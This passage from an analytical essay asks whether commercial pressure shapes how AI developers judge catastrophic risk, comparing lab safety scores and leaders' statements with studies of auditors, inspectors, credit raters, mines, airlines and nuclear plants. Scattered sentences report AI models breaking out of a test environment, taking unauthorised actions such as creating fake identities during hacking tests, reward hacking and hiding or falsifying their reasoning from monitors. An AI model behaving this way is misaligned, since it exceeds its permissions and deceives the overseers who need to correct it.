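The criticism is strongest where models' laboratory results are better than their paid work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 167-year-old conjecture. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 89.3% on a test of ordinary computer use. But on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, its work matched or beat a human professional's only 41.3% of the time. A researcher who watches a model help prove a famous conjecture could easily assume that it can also do a freelancer's job.

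The reply is that such researchers simply see what models can do before it becomes cheap. Anthropic's prices and scores during 2026 allow a rough test of this. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the September price, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the November price and both scores.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Price per million output tokens | Remote Labor Index |
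|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | $125 | Not given |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $50 | Not given |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $50 | 17.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 41.3% |

The series mostly supports the reply. In April only selected partners could use a Mythos-class model, at $125 per million tokens. Seven months later anyone could buy a stronger general model for 68% less, though it had safeguards on hacking and biology. The 31-million-token run would have cost about $3,900 at April's price. The gap in paid work also narrowed quickly, since the score more than doubled in about ten weeks. When *Remote Labor Index* introduced the index in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%.

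However, the price fell unevenly. Most of the drop came when Anthropic moved from a restricted preview to a commercial product, and from June to November the price of its top public model fell by only 20%. Customers also pay a high premium for the newest abilities. The Decoder reports that running a standard set of tests cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Claude Opus 4.8, though Fable 5 scored only 5.7% higher. Customers who waited a few weeks could avoid that premium, because Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

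This evidence suggests that in 2026, staff at frontier companies were seeing abilities that ordinary customers would get months later. But it covers only one company's prices over seven months, which is too little to establish how good staff foresight is in general. Companies could test that foresight by having staff record when they expect a $200 subscriber to have access to what an internal model can do today, then checking the forecasts later.

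Affordability also matters more for jobs than for catastrophic risk. Office work changes when millions of people can pay for a model, but one well-funded attacker could cause a disaster, and a $1,250 bill would not deter a criminal group or a state. A loss of control does not require customers either. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, where OpenAI was paying for the computing power.

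A narrower form of the criticism still holds, because abundant computing power helps most on tasks where a model can check its own work. Staff who have watched a model prove theorems may therefore have good reason to expect rapid progress in hacking, but they could overestimate how soon the same model will help someone build a biological weapon.

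## Whether developers under different constraints judge the risk differently

A comparison of nine developers does not show that those most dependent on sales warn least and test least, as would be expected if the need for revenue made companies play down danger. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling models, yet their leaders warn of catastrophe more often than most. Independent reviewers rate their testing as highly as that of Google DeepMind, which can draw on Alphabet's advertising profits.

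### Nine developers compared

The scores below come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. A company's score is the average of its six grades, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the scores predate OpenAI's training pauses and the break-ins by AI models that summer.

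The institute also graded Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which the table leaves out. It did not grade two companies in the table, Safe Superintelligence and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. The testing grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation and the use of outside evaluators. It applies to the model named beside it, and several of the companies have since released newer models.

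| Developer | Main source of money | Dependence on sales | Latest known statement on the risk | Safety framework | Testing grade (model) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model sales, shares | High | November 2026: Dario Amodei promised to take as long as safety requires | Yes | C+ (Claude Opus 4.7) | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Investors, model sales | High | By late November 2026: Sam Altman praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development | Yes | C+ (GPT-5.5) | 2.28 |
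| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's advertising | Low | By July 2026: Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause | Yes | C+ (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 2.01 |
| Meta | Advertising | Low | February 2026: Alexandr Wang, its AI chief, said Meta had to develop AI responsibly | Yes | D+ (Muse Spark) | 1.32 |
| xAI | SpaceX, investors | Partial | September 2026: Elon Musk agreed with Amodei's call to slow down | Yes | D- (Grok 4.1) | 0.65 |
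| Mistral | Investors, business customers | High | February 2026: Arthur Mensch called such warnings "distraction tactics" | None | F (Large 3) | 0.33 |
| Cohere | Investors, business customers | High | Unknown | Yes, without capability thresholds | Not graded | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | Founder's hedge fund | Unknown | Late 2025: a researcher warned of "dangerous" effects on society and jobs | None | F (V3.2) | 0.47 |
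| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | None as of August 2026 | Unknown | None known | No public model as of August 2026 | Not graded |

Leaders at Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek may have said more since June. xAI is now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

### Whether money explains the differences

The examples of Mistral and Cohere seem to support the idea that business customers draw a company's attention away from extreme risk. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argues that some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would lock out smaller competitors. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework, but it had not done so two years later. Cohere has published one, but METR does not list it among those with capability thresholds. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination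 and insecure code, all of which could embarrass a business customer or expose it to lawsuits.

Other companies with business customers don't fit this pattern. Amazon and Microsoft sell to businesses on a far larger scale, and their frameworks set thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Anthropic also earns most of its revenue from businesses. Mistral and Cohere are much smaller than these three, and expensive rules burden small companies more. Mensch's view suits Mistral commercially, but he may also sincerely hold it.

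The richest companies do not warn the most about catastrophe either. Meta's leaders have said little about it, and Google's leaders disagree. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared the danger to climate change and says it is unclear how controllable superintelligence will be. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said in 2025 that "The biggest risk could be missing out." Both men work for the same rich company, so its wealth cannot explain why they differ. Their jobs might explain it, since Pichai answers to Alphabet's shareholders, and so might the beliefs that led Hassabis into AI research.

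Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Google and Meta were not short of money, so the common cause cannot be a lack of funds. It could be competition, which affects rich and poor developers alike.

Safe Superintelligence, the one clear case of a lab without a product, is insulated from customers and has no known safety framework or published tests or estimates of risk. Its staff may test carefully in private, but the company has few occasions to report the results. It has no product releases that would call for system cards, and without revenue it falls below the $500 million threshold at which California's main disclosure duties begin. One company is too little evidence for a general rule about labs insulated from customers.

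Public warnings are also a poor guide to how carefully a company works. Musk told jurors in the spring of 2026 that AI "could kill us all", but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company had published no data on how well its models could automate AI research, and had no procedure linking crossed thresholds to release decisions. Peng Zhang, who heads the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. Z.ai has published no framework and received an F for testing and an overall score of 0.88.

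### What the index scores measure

A company's score depends heavily on how much it discloses. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places, with an average score of 1.83, and the four that did not answer averaged 0.58. If answering were unrelated to the score, a split this clean would occur less than 1% of the time. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but reviewers also cannot give credit for practices they don't know about. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh when it stopped answering, which may reflect less careful practices or only less disclosure.

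The grades also vary more for openness than for preparation. On the institute's scale, the best and worst grades are 2.6 points apart for information sharing (B+ and D-) but only 1.3 points apart for existential safety (D+ and F), which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed people. Treating the overall score as a measure of safety would therefore overstate how far ahead the leading companies are.

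The institute also has its own position on AI. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 letter on superintelligence, which the institute promoted. Another is how openly the company's leaders discuss extreme risks. A company can therefore lose points if its leaders publicly dismiss the risk of catastrophe, so some of the link between warnings and high scores comes from the design of the index. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but reviewers could weight each one as they liked within its area.

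A narrower ranking puts the companies in a different order. Guidelight AI Standards, which former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler co-founded, graded five labs on their published plans for containing an AI system that escapes. According to ZURB, OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused some of its work and described the steps it took. Anthropic, first in the institute's index, tied with Meta for last. Both rankings can be right, because Guidelight looked at only one kind of plan and credited OpenAI for pauses that came after the institute had finished, but neither is enough to call one company the most careful.

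Differences between companies may also matter less than a weakness they share. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by early 2025. None set out a process for estimating the total risk from the company's work, including dangers nobody has thought of. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of frontier AI development, suspect that the companies left this out deliberately, because they expect that an honest total would scare off investors and invite regulators.

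Companies with such different finances make the same omission, which suggests that the need for revenue is not the only reason. Nobody has a reliable method for calculating the total, and that would also stop a lab insulated from commercial pressure. Collman and colleagues reply that NASA publishes estimates of catastrophic failure even when it is uncertain, and that a rough number with wide error bars is better than none. Their criticism of the frameworks is fair, but their explanation of the companies' motives is conjecture.

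### What expert surveys can add

A survey that asked people at AI companies and at universities the same questions would avoid many of these problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study began with 272 experts in September 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

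The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive races that lead developers to release unsafe systems. With practical, affordable precautions, the average estimate for races fell to 7%.

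However, the published results do not separate the experts by employer. Of the 227 who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only 9 at frontier AI companies. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, but nine people are too few for a useful comparison. If individual estimates typically lie about 25 percentage points from the average, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 17 points, nearly as large as the average estimate for dangerous capabilities. The margin would be even wider because experts rated only the risks they knew well. About 44% of the panel claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, and at that rate only about four of the nine would have rated that risk.

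The panel is also not a neutral baseline for judging company leaders' views. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry more than other experts, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The definitions also differ. Amodei's 25% was for a very bad outcome for humanity, with no time limit, whereas the panel's 21.5% was for a catastrophe within five years, and $100 billion in losses would count as one. Mensch's dismissal of extreme risk is clearly far from the panel's view, but these numbers can't show whether Amodei is more or less worried than the average panellist.

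### Disagreement inside Anthropic and OpenAI

People at the same company face the same commercial pressure, yet they disagree about the danger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at both companies. Some insiders think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A middle option is to keep future frontier models inside the company.

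The worried researchers give technical reasons. Models trained by reinforcement learning get better at cheating for a higher score, including by getting around safety rules. Some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write out a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. These observations are about particular models, so another researcher with access could check them, though the public cannot.

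Several employees told Mills that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and some feared that the executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a contrary claim: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." The same speaker said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both accounts could be accurate. An executive may be very worried and still approve the next training run, and staff who see only the approval may conclude that they aren't worried. In that case, commercial pressure would be affecting executives' decisions but not their beliefs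 about the risk.

Growth may also have changed the mix of opinions at Anthropic. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Most of the early staff had come from the AI safety community. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Among them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic told Nolan that it remained true to its vision of putting safety first.

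These articles do not show how common such worries are. Two dozen sources are a small share of two companies with thousands of employees, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Few employees have publicly supported a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute counted six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signatories of the October 2025 letter. But signing it is a stronger step than doubting that one model is safe, and could harm an employee's career.

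The lack of similar reports from other developers is not evidence that their staff are content. The institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company and for suppressing dissent in other ways. Reporters also pay more attention to Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that tolerate public disagreement may therefore look more divided than those that suppress it.

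### Why the comparison cannot prove a cause

Researchers who worry about catastrophe choose certain employers, and this alone could produce large differences between companies' risk estimates. Suppose half of all AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other half put it at 2%. If worried researchers make up 80% of one lab's staff and 20% of another's, the average estimates will be 16.4% and 5.6%, even though nobody at either lab has changed their mind because of money. Resignations have a similar effect, since the average falls when someone like Coxon leaves, even if everyone who stays is as worried as before.

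Anthropic's founders worried about AI's risks before they had customers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article by The Information, describes Amodei's time at OpenAI. Before the company began training GPT-3, his safety team feared that the model might reach human-level ability, and their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. In 2026 a director of Anthropic proposed a campaign to promote AI's benefits, such as new medicines, and Amodei immediately refused. Investors' wishes evidently do not determine everything he says about risk. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, recalls that it took a long time to see Anthropic as a business, since the lab seemed more cautious and less commercial than OpenAI. Revenue cannot have caused Anthropic's initial caution, though it could have strengthened or weakened it later.

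Staff at the leading labs also see stronger models and more alarming behaviour than anyone else does. Anthropic used an unreleased system, Model 2, heavily for coding and other internal work in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities (Axios). Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from an OpenAI model. An engineer at Mistral or Cohere who had worked only with weaker models could reasonably be less worried.

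A weaker model may also actually be safer. DeepSeek did not have one of the ten most capable models when the Future of Life Institute chose its companies in April 2026. If a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, a short test and a calm statement may be enough, although both would look careless beside Anthropic's reports. This defends only a company's assessment of its own models. Mensch dismisses extreme risk from AI in general, and he can infer little from the weakness of Mistral's models about what a more advanced developer might build.

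The country a company operates in affects what it says as well as what it does. The Chinese government reportedly told DeepSeek in 2025 not to speak to the media without approval, so the chief executive's beliefs can't be inferred from his silence. Chinese rules require providers to remove illegal content and report it to the authorities, but a company can do this without publishing anything about catastrophic risk. The institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese law to make the grades fairer, but it could not supply documents that companies had never published.

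No statistical adjustment could isolate the effect of commercial pressure when there are only nine companies and at least as many other explanations for their different judgments of risk. The most capable developers also have most of the worried staff, the best-known critics and the largest budgets. Adding more small companies would not separate these factors, because small companies differ from the leaders on all of them.

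### Following one company over time

Comparing a company with its own past removes some of these problems, since its country, founders and much of its culture stay the same while its finances change. OpenAI has the longest history for this kind of comparison.

| Year | OpenAI's finances | Public position of Altman or the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A new non-profit | AI will most likely lead to the end of the world |
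| 2023 | Selling access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 | OpenAI will act as if the risks are existential, and the government should license developers |
| 2025 | Revenue of $13 billion and an operating loss of $21 billion | Life with superhuman AI will feel "impressive but manageable", and requiring government approval would be "disastrous" |
| Late 2026 | Losing about $11 billion a quarter and preparing to sell shares | OpenAI paused some training twice, and Altman praised industry-wide limits |

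OpenAI's record up to 2025 fits the theory that commercial pressure softens warnings. Altman became more optimistic as the company came to depend on customers and investors, although it still described superintelligence as potentially catastrophic in November 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded a team meant to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone (Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026)). The theory fits less well six months later, when OpenAI became more cautious after its models' break-ins even though it was losing more money than ever.

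Altman's tone may also have softened because hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT by 2025 without a catastrophe, and he learned from this that early fears were too strong. A change in one company's statements is not enough to show whether its leaders were responding to evidence or believing what they wanted to believe.

Anthropic weakened its commitments while its warnings grew sharper. Its first policy committed it to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, but Collman and colleagues found that the March 2025 version omitted this commitment. In January 2026 Amodei published one of his sharpest warnings, and in February the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In mid-August it still saw no need to slow down. Early in September, Anthropic released updated models that addressed customers' complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals,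 according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Later that month its leaders said that progress was becoming too fast to keep safe.

Anthropic's leaders have weakened the company's commitments without softening their warnings. If commercial pressure had mainly changed what they believed, their warnings should have grown milder too. The pattern fits a company that recognises the danger but sets stricter conditions for acting alone. However, public statements are an imperfect record of belief, and Anthropic's leaders may have become more worried for reasons unrelated to money, such as the abilities of their newest models.

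Researchers could test this better by having the same people judge the same evidence at different times. A company could take the test results for an old model, remove the model's name and date, and ask assessors to estimate the chance that the model had crossed a threshold. The assessors would do this once when no launch was near and again just before a launch, with several sets of results so that nobody just repeated an earlier answer. Since the evidence would not change, any shift in their estimates would have to come from the assessors or their circumstances.

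Comparing two companies could help separate the effect of an approaching launch from ordinary learning. Suppose assessors at a company about to launch a model lower their average estimate of catastrophic risk from 20% to 12%, while assessors at a company with no launch planned review the same material and lower theirs from 20% to 17%. If learning accounts for a drop of 3 percentage points at both companies, the approaching launch may explain the other 5 points at the first. The comparison would have to follow the same people over time, because hiring and resignations could otherwise change the averages.

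Researchers could also compare developers' assessments from before and after funding rounds and share sales, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings. They would need internal estimates, since lawyers check public statements more closely around a share sale. Safe Superintelligence could be the most informative case. If its staff estimated the risk before the company's first launch and again a year later, researchers could see whether gaining customers changes how the same people judge the same danger.

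## What other industries show about pressure, safety and honest assessment

Other industries offer better evidence on the causal effects of pressure than anything yet available on AI companies. Researchers have followed the same factories, airlines and inspectors as their finances or competition changed, and in one case ran a randomised trial. They have studied auditors, vehicle inspectors and credit raters to test whether pressure makes reports less honest, and factories, mines, airlines and nuclear plants to test whether it makes the work more dangerous.

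### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

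For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to either the existing rules or new ones, and followed them for two years.

| Question | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
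| Who paid? | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings? | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated 20% of them without warning |
| Did accuracy pay? | No | In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the existing system and found that 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut it most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, so they had the most to lose from an accurate report.

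Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired it. The improvement therefore came from the rules rather than from different auditors. Comparisons of AI companies cannot rule out the equivalent explanation, that cautious people have joined cautious employers.

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because all the changes were introduced together. Higher pay alone would probably not have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an honest audit cost about 26,000 rupees more than the old kind, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who expected no checks would have earned more by taking the higher fee and inventing the readings.

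Gujarat's auditors presumably knew when they had made up a reading. People at an AI company who engage in motivated reasoning would usually believe their own conclusions, so a penalty for lying would do little to correct them. The mistake could still be exposed if someone else repeated the test.

### Vehicle inspectors and credit raters who compete for business

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state fixes, so they can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car. A garage that loses a driver may also lose years of repair work, which can be worth more than $2,000 a year for a single car.

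The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for neighbourhood and the cars' make, age and mileage. About 7% of cars failed, so with each extra competitor, facilities passed roughly one more in every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect of each further competitor shrank but remained positive up to the sixth.

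Bennett and colleagues checked whether garages in crowded areas might have become lenient for a reason other than competition, such as learning tricks from their neighbours. They looked at facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and electricity companies. These facilities had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby. They were also stricter to begin with, passing about 4 percentage points fewer vehicles than public garages after the same adjustments. Among public garages, competition had the most effect on new businesses and on cars whose results were easiest to manipulate.

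An organisation can test its own equipment strictly if it has little to lose from a bad result. A power company that finds a fault in its van, for example, can repair it. Similarly, an AI developer can still fix problems cheaply early in training. Just before a launch, it has more to lose, like a garage that will lose a customer if the car it is inspecting fails.

Tighter limits do not necessarily change what inspectors pass. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* examines what happened when a state lowered its vehicle emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. The number of results also dropped abruptly at the limit, much as false readings in Gujarat clustered just below the limit there. Outsiders would struggle to detect the same pattern in AI companies' test scores, because there are far too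 few frontier models for a cluster to stand out and many capability thresholds are not numerical.

Credit ratings are closer to catastrophic risk assessments, because the rater estimates the chance of an event that may be years away. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the American market until a third, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly.

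Where Fitch had gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. The ratings also predicted default less well. When Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's had rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it had rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

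Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition made a good reputation less valuable to credit rating agencies. An agency that gives an honest but unwelcome rating may lose a client, and it accepts this because accuracy will bring business later. If rivals are likely to take much of that later business, the agency has less reason to be honest. Defaults are also rare, so an inflated rating may go unnoticed for years, which weakens the incentive further.

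Competition was not necessarily the cause, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were already changing. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it had grown faster where borrowing or profits were rising. They also got similar results using only the growth predicted by Fitch's 1995 market share. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question, weighing the opposite view that agencies protect their reputations even under competition. The evidence on government ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

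These agencies and garages compete to sell assessments, whereas AI developers compete to sell models. The comparison would be closest if developers could choose among several outside evaluators and each evaluator needed the work.

### Shortage of money, lost sales and accidents

A company that reports honestly may still spend too little on safety. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. The study compared each workplace with its own record, so lasting differences between workplaces cannot explain the increase. But debt may not be the cause, because a company in decline might both borrow more and manage its workplaces badly.

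Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due when credit was scarce.
- Large swings in the oil price changed the income of oil producers that also owned unrelated businesses, and the study followed injuries at those other businesses.

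Across these tests, more cash generally led to fewer injuries. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowered the injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test involved only 19 affected companies, and none of the tests is as reliable as a randomised trial. Still, if cash were not the cause, something else would have to have produced the same pattern in three unrelated situations.

Spending on safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees. Investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Lenders can add to such pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke their loan terms and creditors gained more influence over them.

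A study of American metal mines suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI could still neglect safety despite having tens of billions of dollars to spend. A rise in metal prices gives a mine more money for safety, but it also makes every hour of lost production more expensive. The study, *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separates the two effects. Price rises substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules, while events that only gave mines more cash reduced injuries. When prices rose, the higher cost of lost production therefore outweighed the benefit of having more money.

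A frontier developer in 2026 is like a mine during a price boom. It can easily afford safety tests, but testing takes chips and engineers away from work that brings in revenue. If developers respond as the mines did, further growth in demand could make them richer but less careful.

Among airlines, the effect of profits on safety may depend on a company's size. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year, or a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures for an average airline in the 1980s. That estimate was only marginally significant, but the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record, so good management, which could both raise profits and prevent crashes, is unlikely to explain it.

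The link was strongest among smaller airlines, and there was no clear effect among the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may have watched them more closely. The first explanation would be reassuring about the richest AI developers, but the second would not, because no AI regulator inspects them the way aviation inspectors inspect airlines.

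Pressure may also be greatest when a company is close to a financial target. *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, describes a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were least likely when profits were well above or well below the airline's goal, and every 10% of distance from the goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Managers who can just reach a target by trimming costs may be the most tempted to do so. If this applies to AI, a listed company about to narrowly miss its quarterly forecast could be under more pressure than one that is losing money as planned.

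### Why nuclear plants did not become less safe

Competition doesn't always make an industry more dangerous. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found no decline in overall safety after the United States deregulated its airlines. The strongest contrary case is nuclear power, where the worst accident would be catastrophic.

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change over the same period at reactors that utilities kept. This method removes any trend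 that affected both groups.

Safety did not get worse at the sold reactors and seems to have improved. After the sales, they had fewer malfunctions that forced unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers were exposed to less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also ran for more hours and produced more electricity, which might have led to more accidents. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) later confirmed the increase in output using additional years of data.

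In an article summarising her research, Hausman (2014) attributes the improvement to the cost of an idle reactor. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner makes a large profit on each hour of operation and loses that profit when a fault or a regulator shuts it down. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run. A 30-day shutdown then costs the owner $21.6 million, excluding repairs. Maintenance that lowers the chance of such a shutdown by 20 percentage points is worth about $4.3 million, so an owner who cares only about profit will pay $2 million for it. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less to gain from such maintenance.

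This motive could also tempt an operator to keep running a reactor that should be shut down. But fires and radiation exposure fell, which is evidence against this, because reluctance to shut down would not by itself reduce either.

The improvement may be smaller than Hausman estimated. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of such research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Lei and Tsai did not find that the sales made reactors more dangerous, so the evidence still contradicts the prediction that market pressure would harm safety.

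Hausman acknowledges that her data cover small failures and that she has to assume these rise and fall with the risk of a disaster. She thinks the result depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She also thinks it may not apply to a plant that is about to close, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

The studies suggest that pressure does less harm, and can even help, when failures are frequent and visible, when the firm pays for them, and when the assessor does not depend on the company it assesses. These conditions come from comparing a handful of industries, and only the Gujarat study varied any of them at random.

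| Case | Are failures frequent and visible? | Who bears most of the cost? | Who assesses safety? | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat plants, existing system | Frequent, but only measurement reveals them | The public | Auditors the plant hires | Many false passes |
| New York garages | Frequent, but hidden from the public | The public | Garages that need the driver's business | More leniency |
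| Credit ratings | Rare and delayed | Investors | Agencies the borrower pays | Higher, less accurate ratings |
| Workplaces | Frequent and recorded | Workers, partly the firm | The firm, with government inspection | More injuries when cash is short |
| Airlines | Rare but obvious | Passengers and the airline | The airline and a regulator | More accidents at less profitable small airlines |
| Nuclear plants | Small faults visible, disasters very rare | The owner for shutdowns, the public for disasters | The owner and a strong regulator | No loss of safety, perhaps a gain |
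| Catastrophic AI risk | No catastrophe so far, some warning signs | The public | Largely the developer | Unknown |

The workplace and airline studies show that safety can suffer under financial pressure even when failures are hard to hide and cost companies money. Cohn and Wardlaw found that each standard deviation increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower company value, yet companies short of cash still had more injuries.

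### Learning from failures that have not happened

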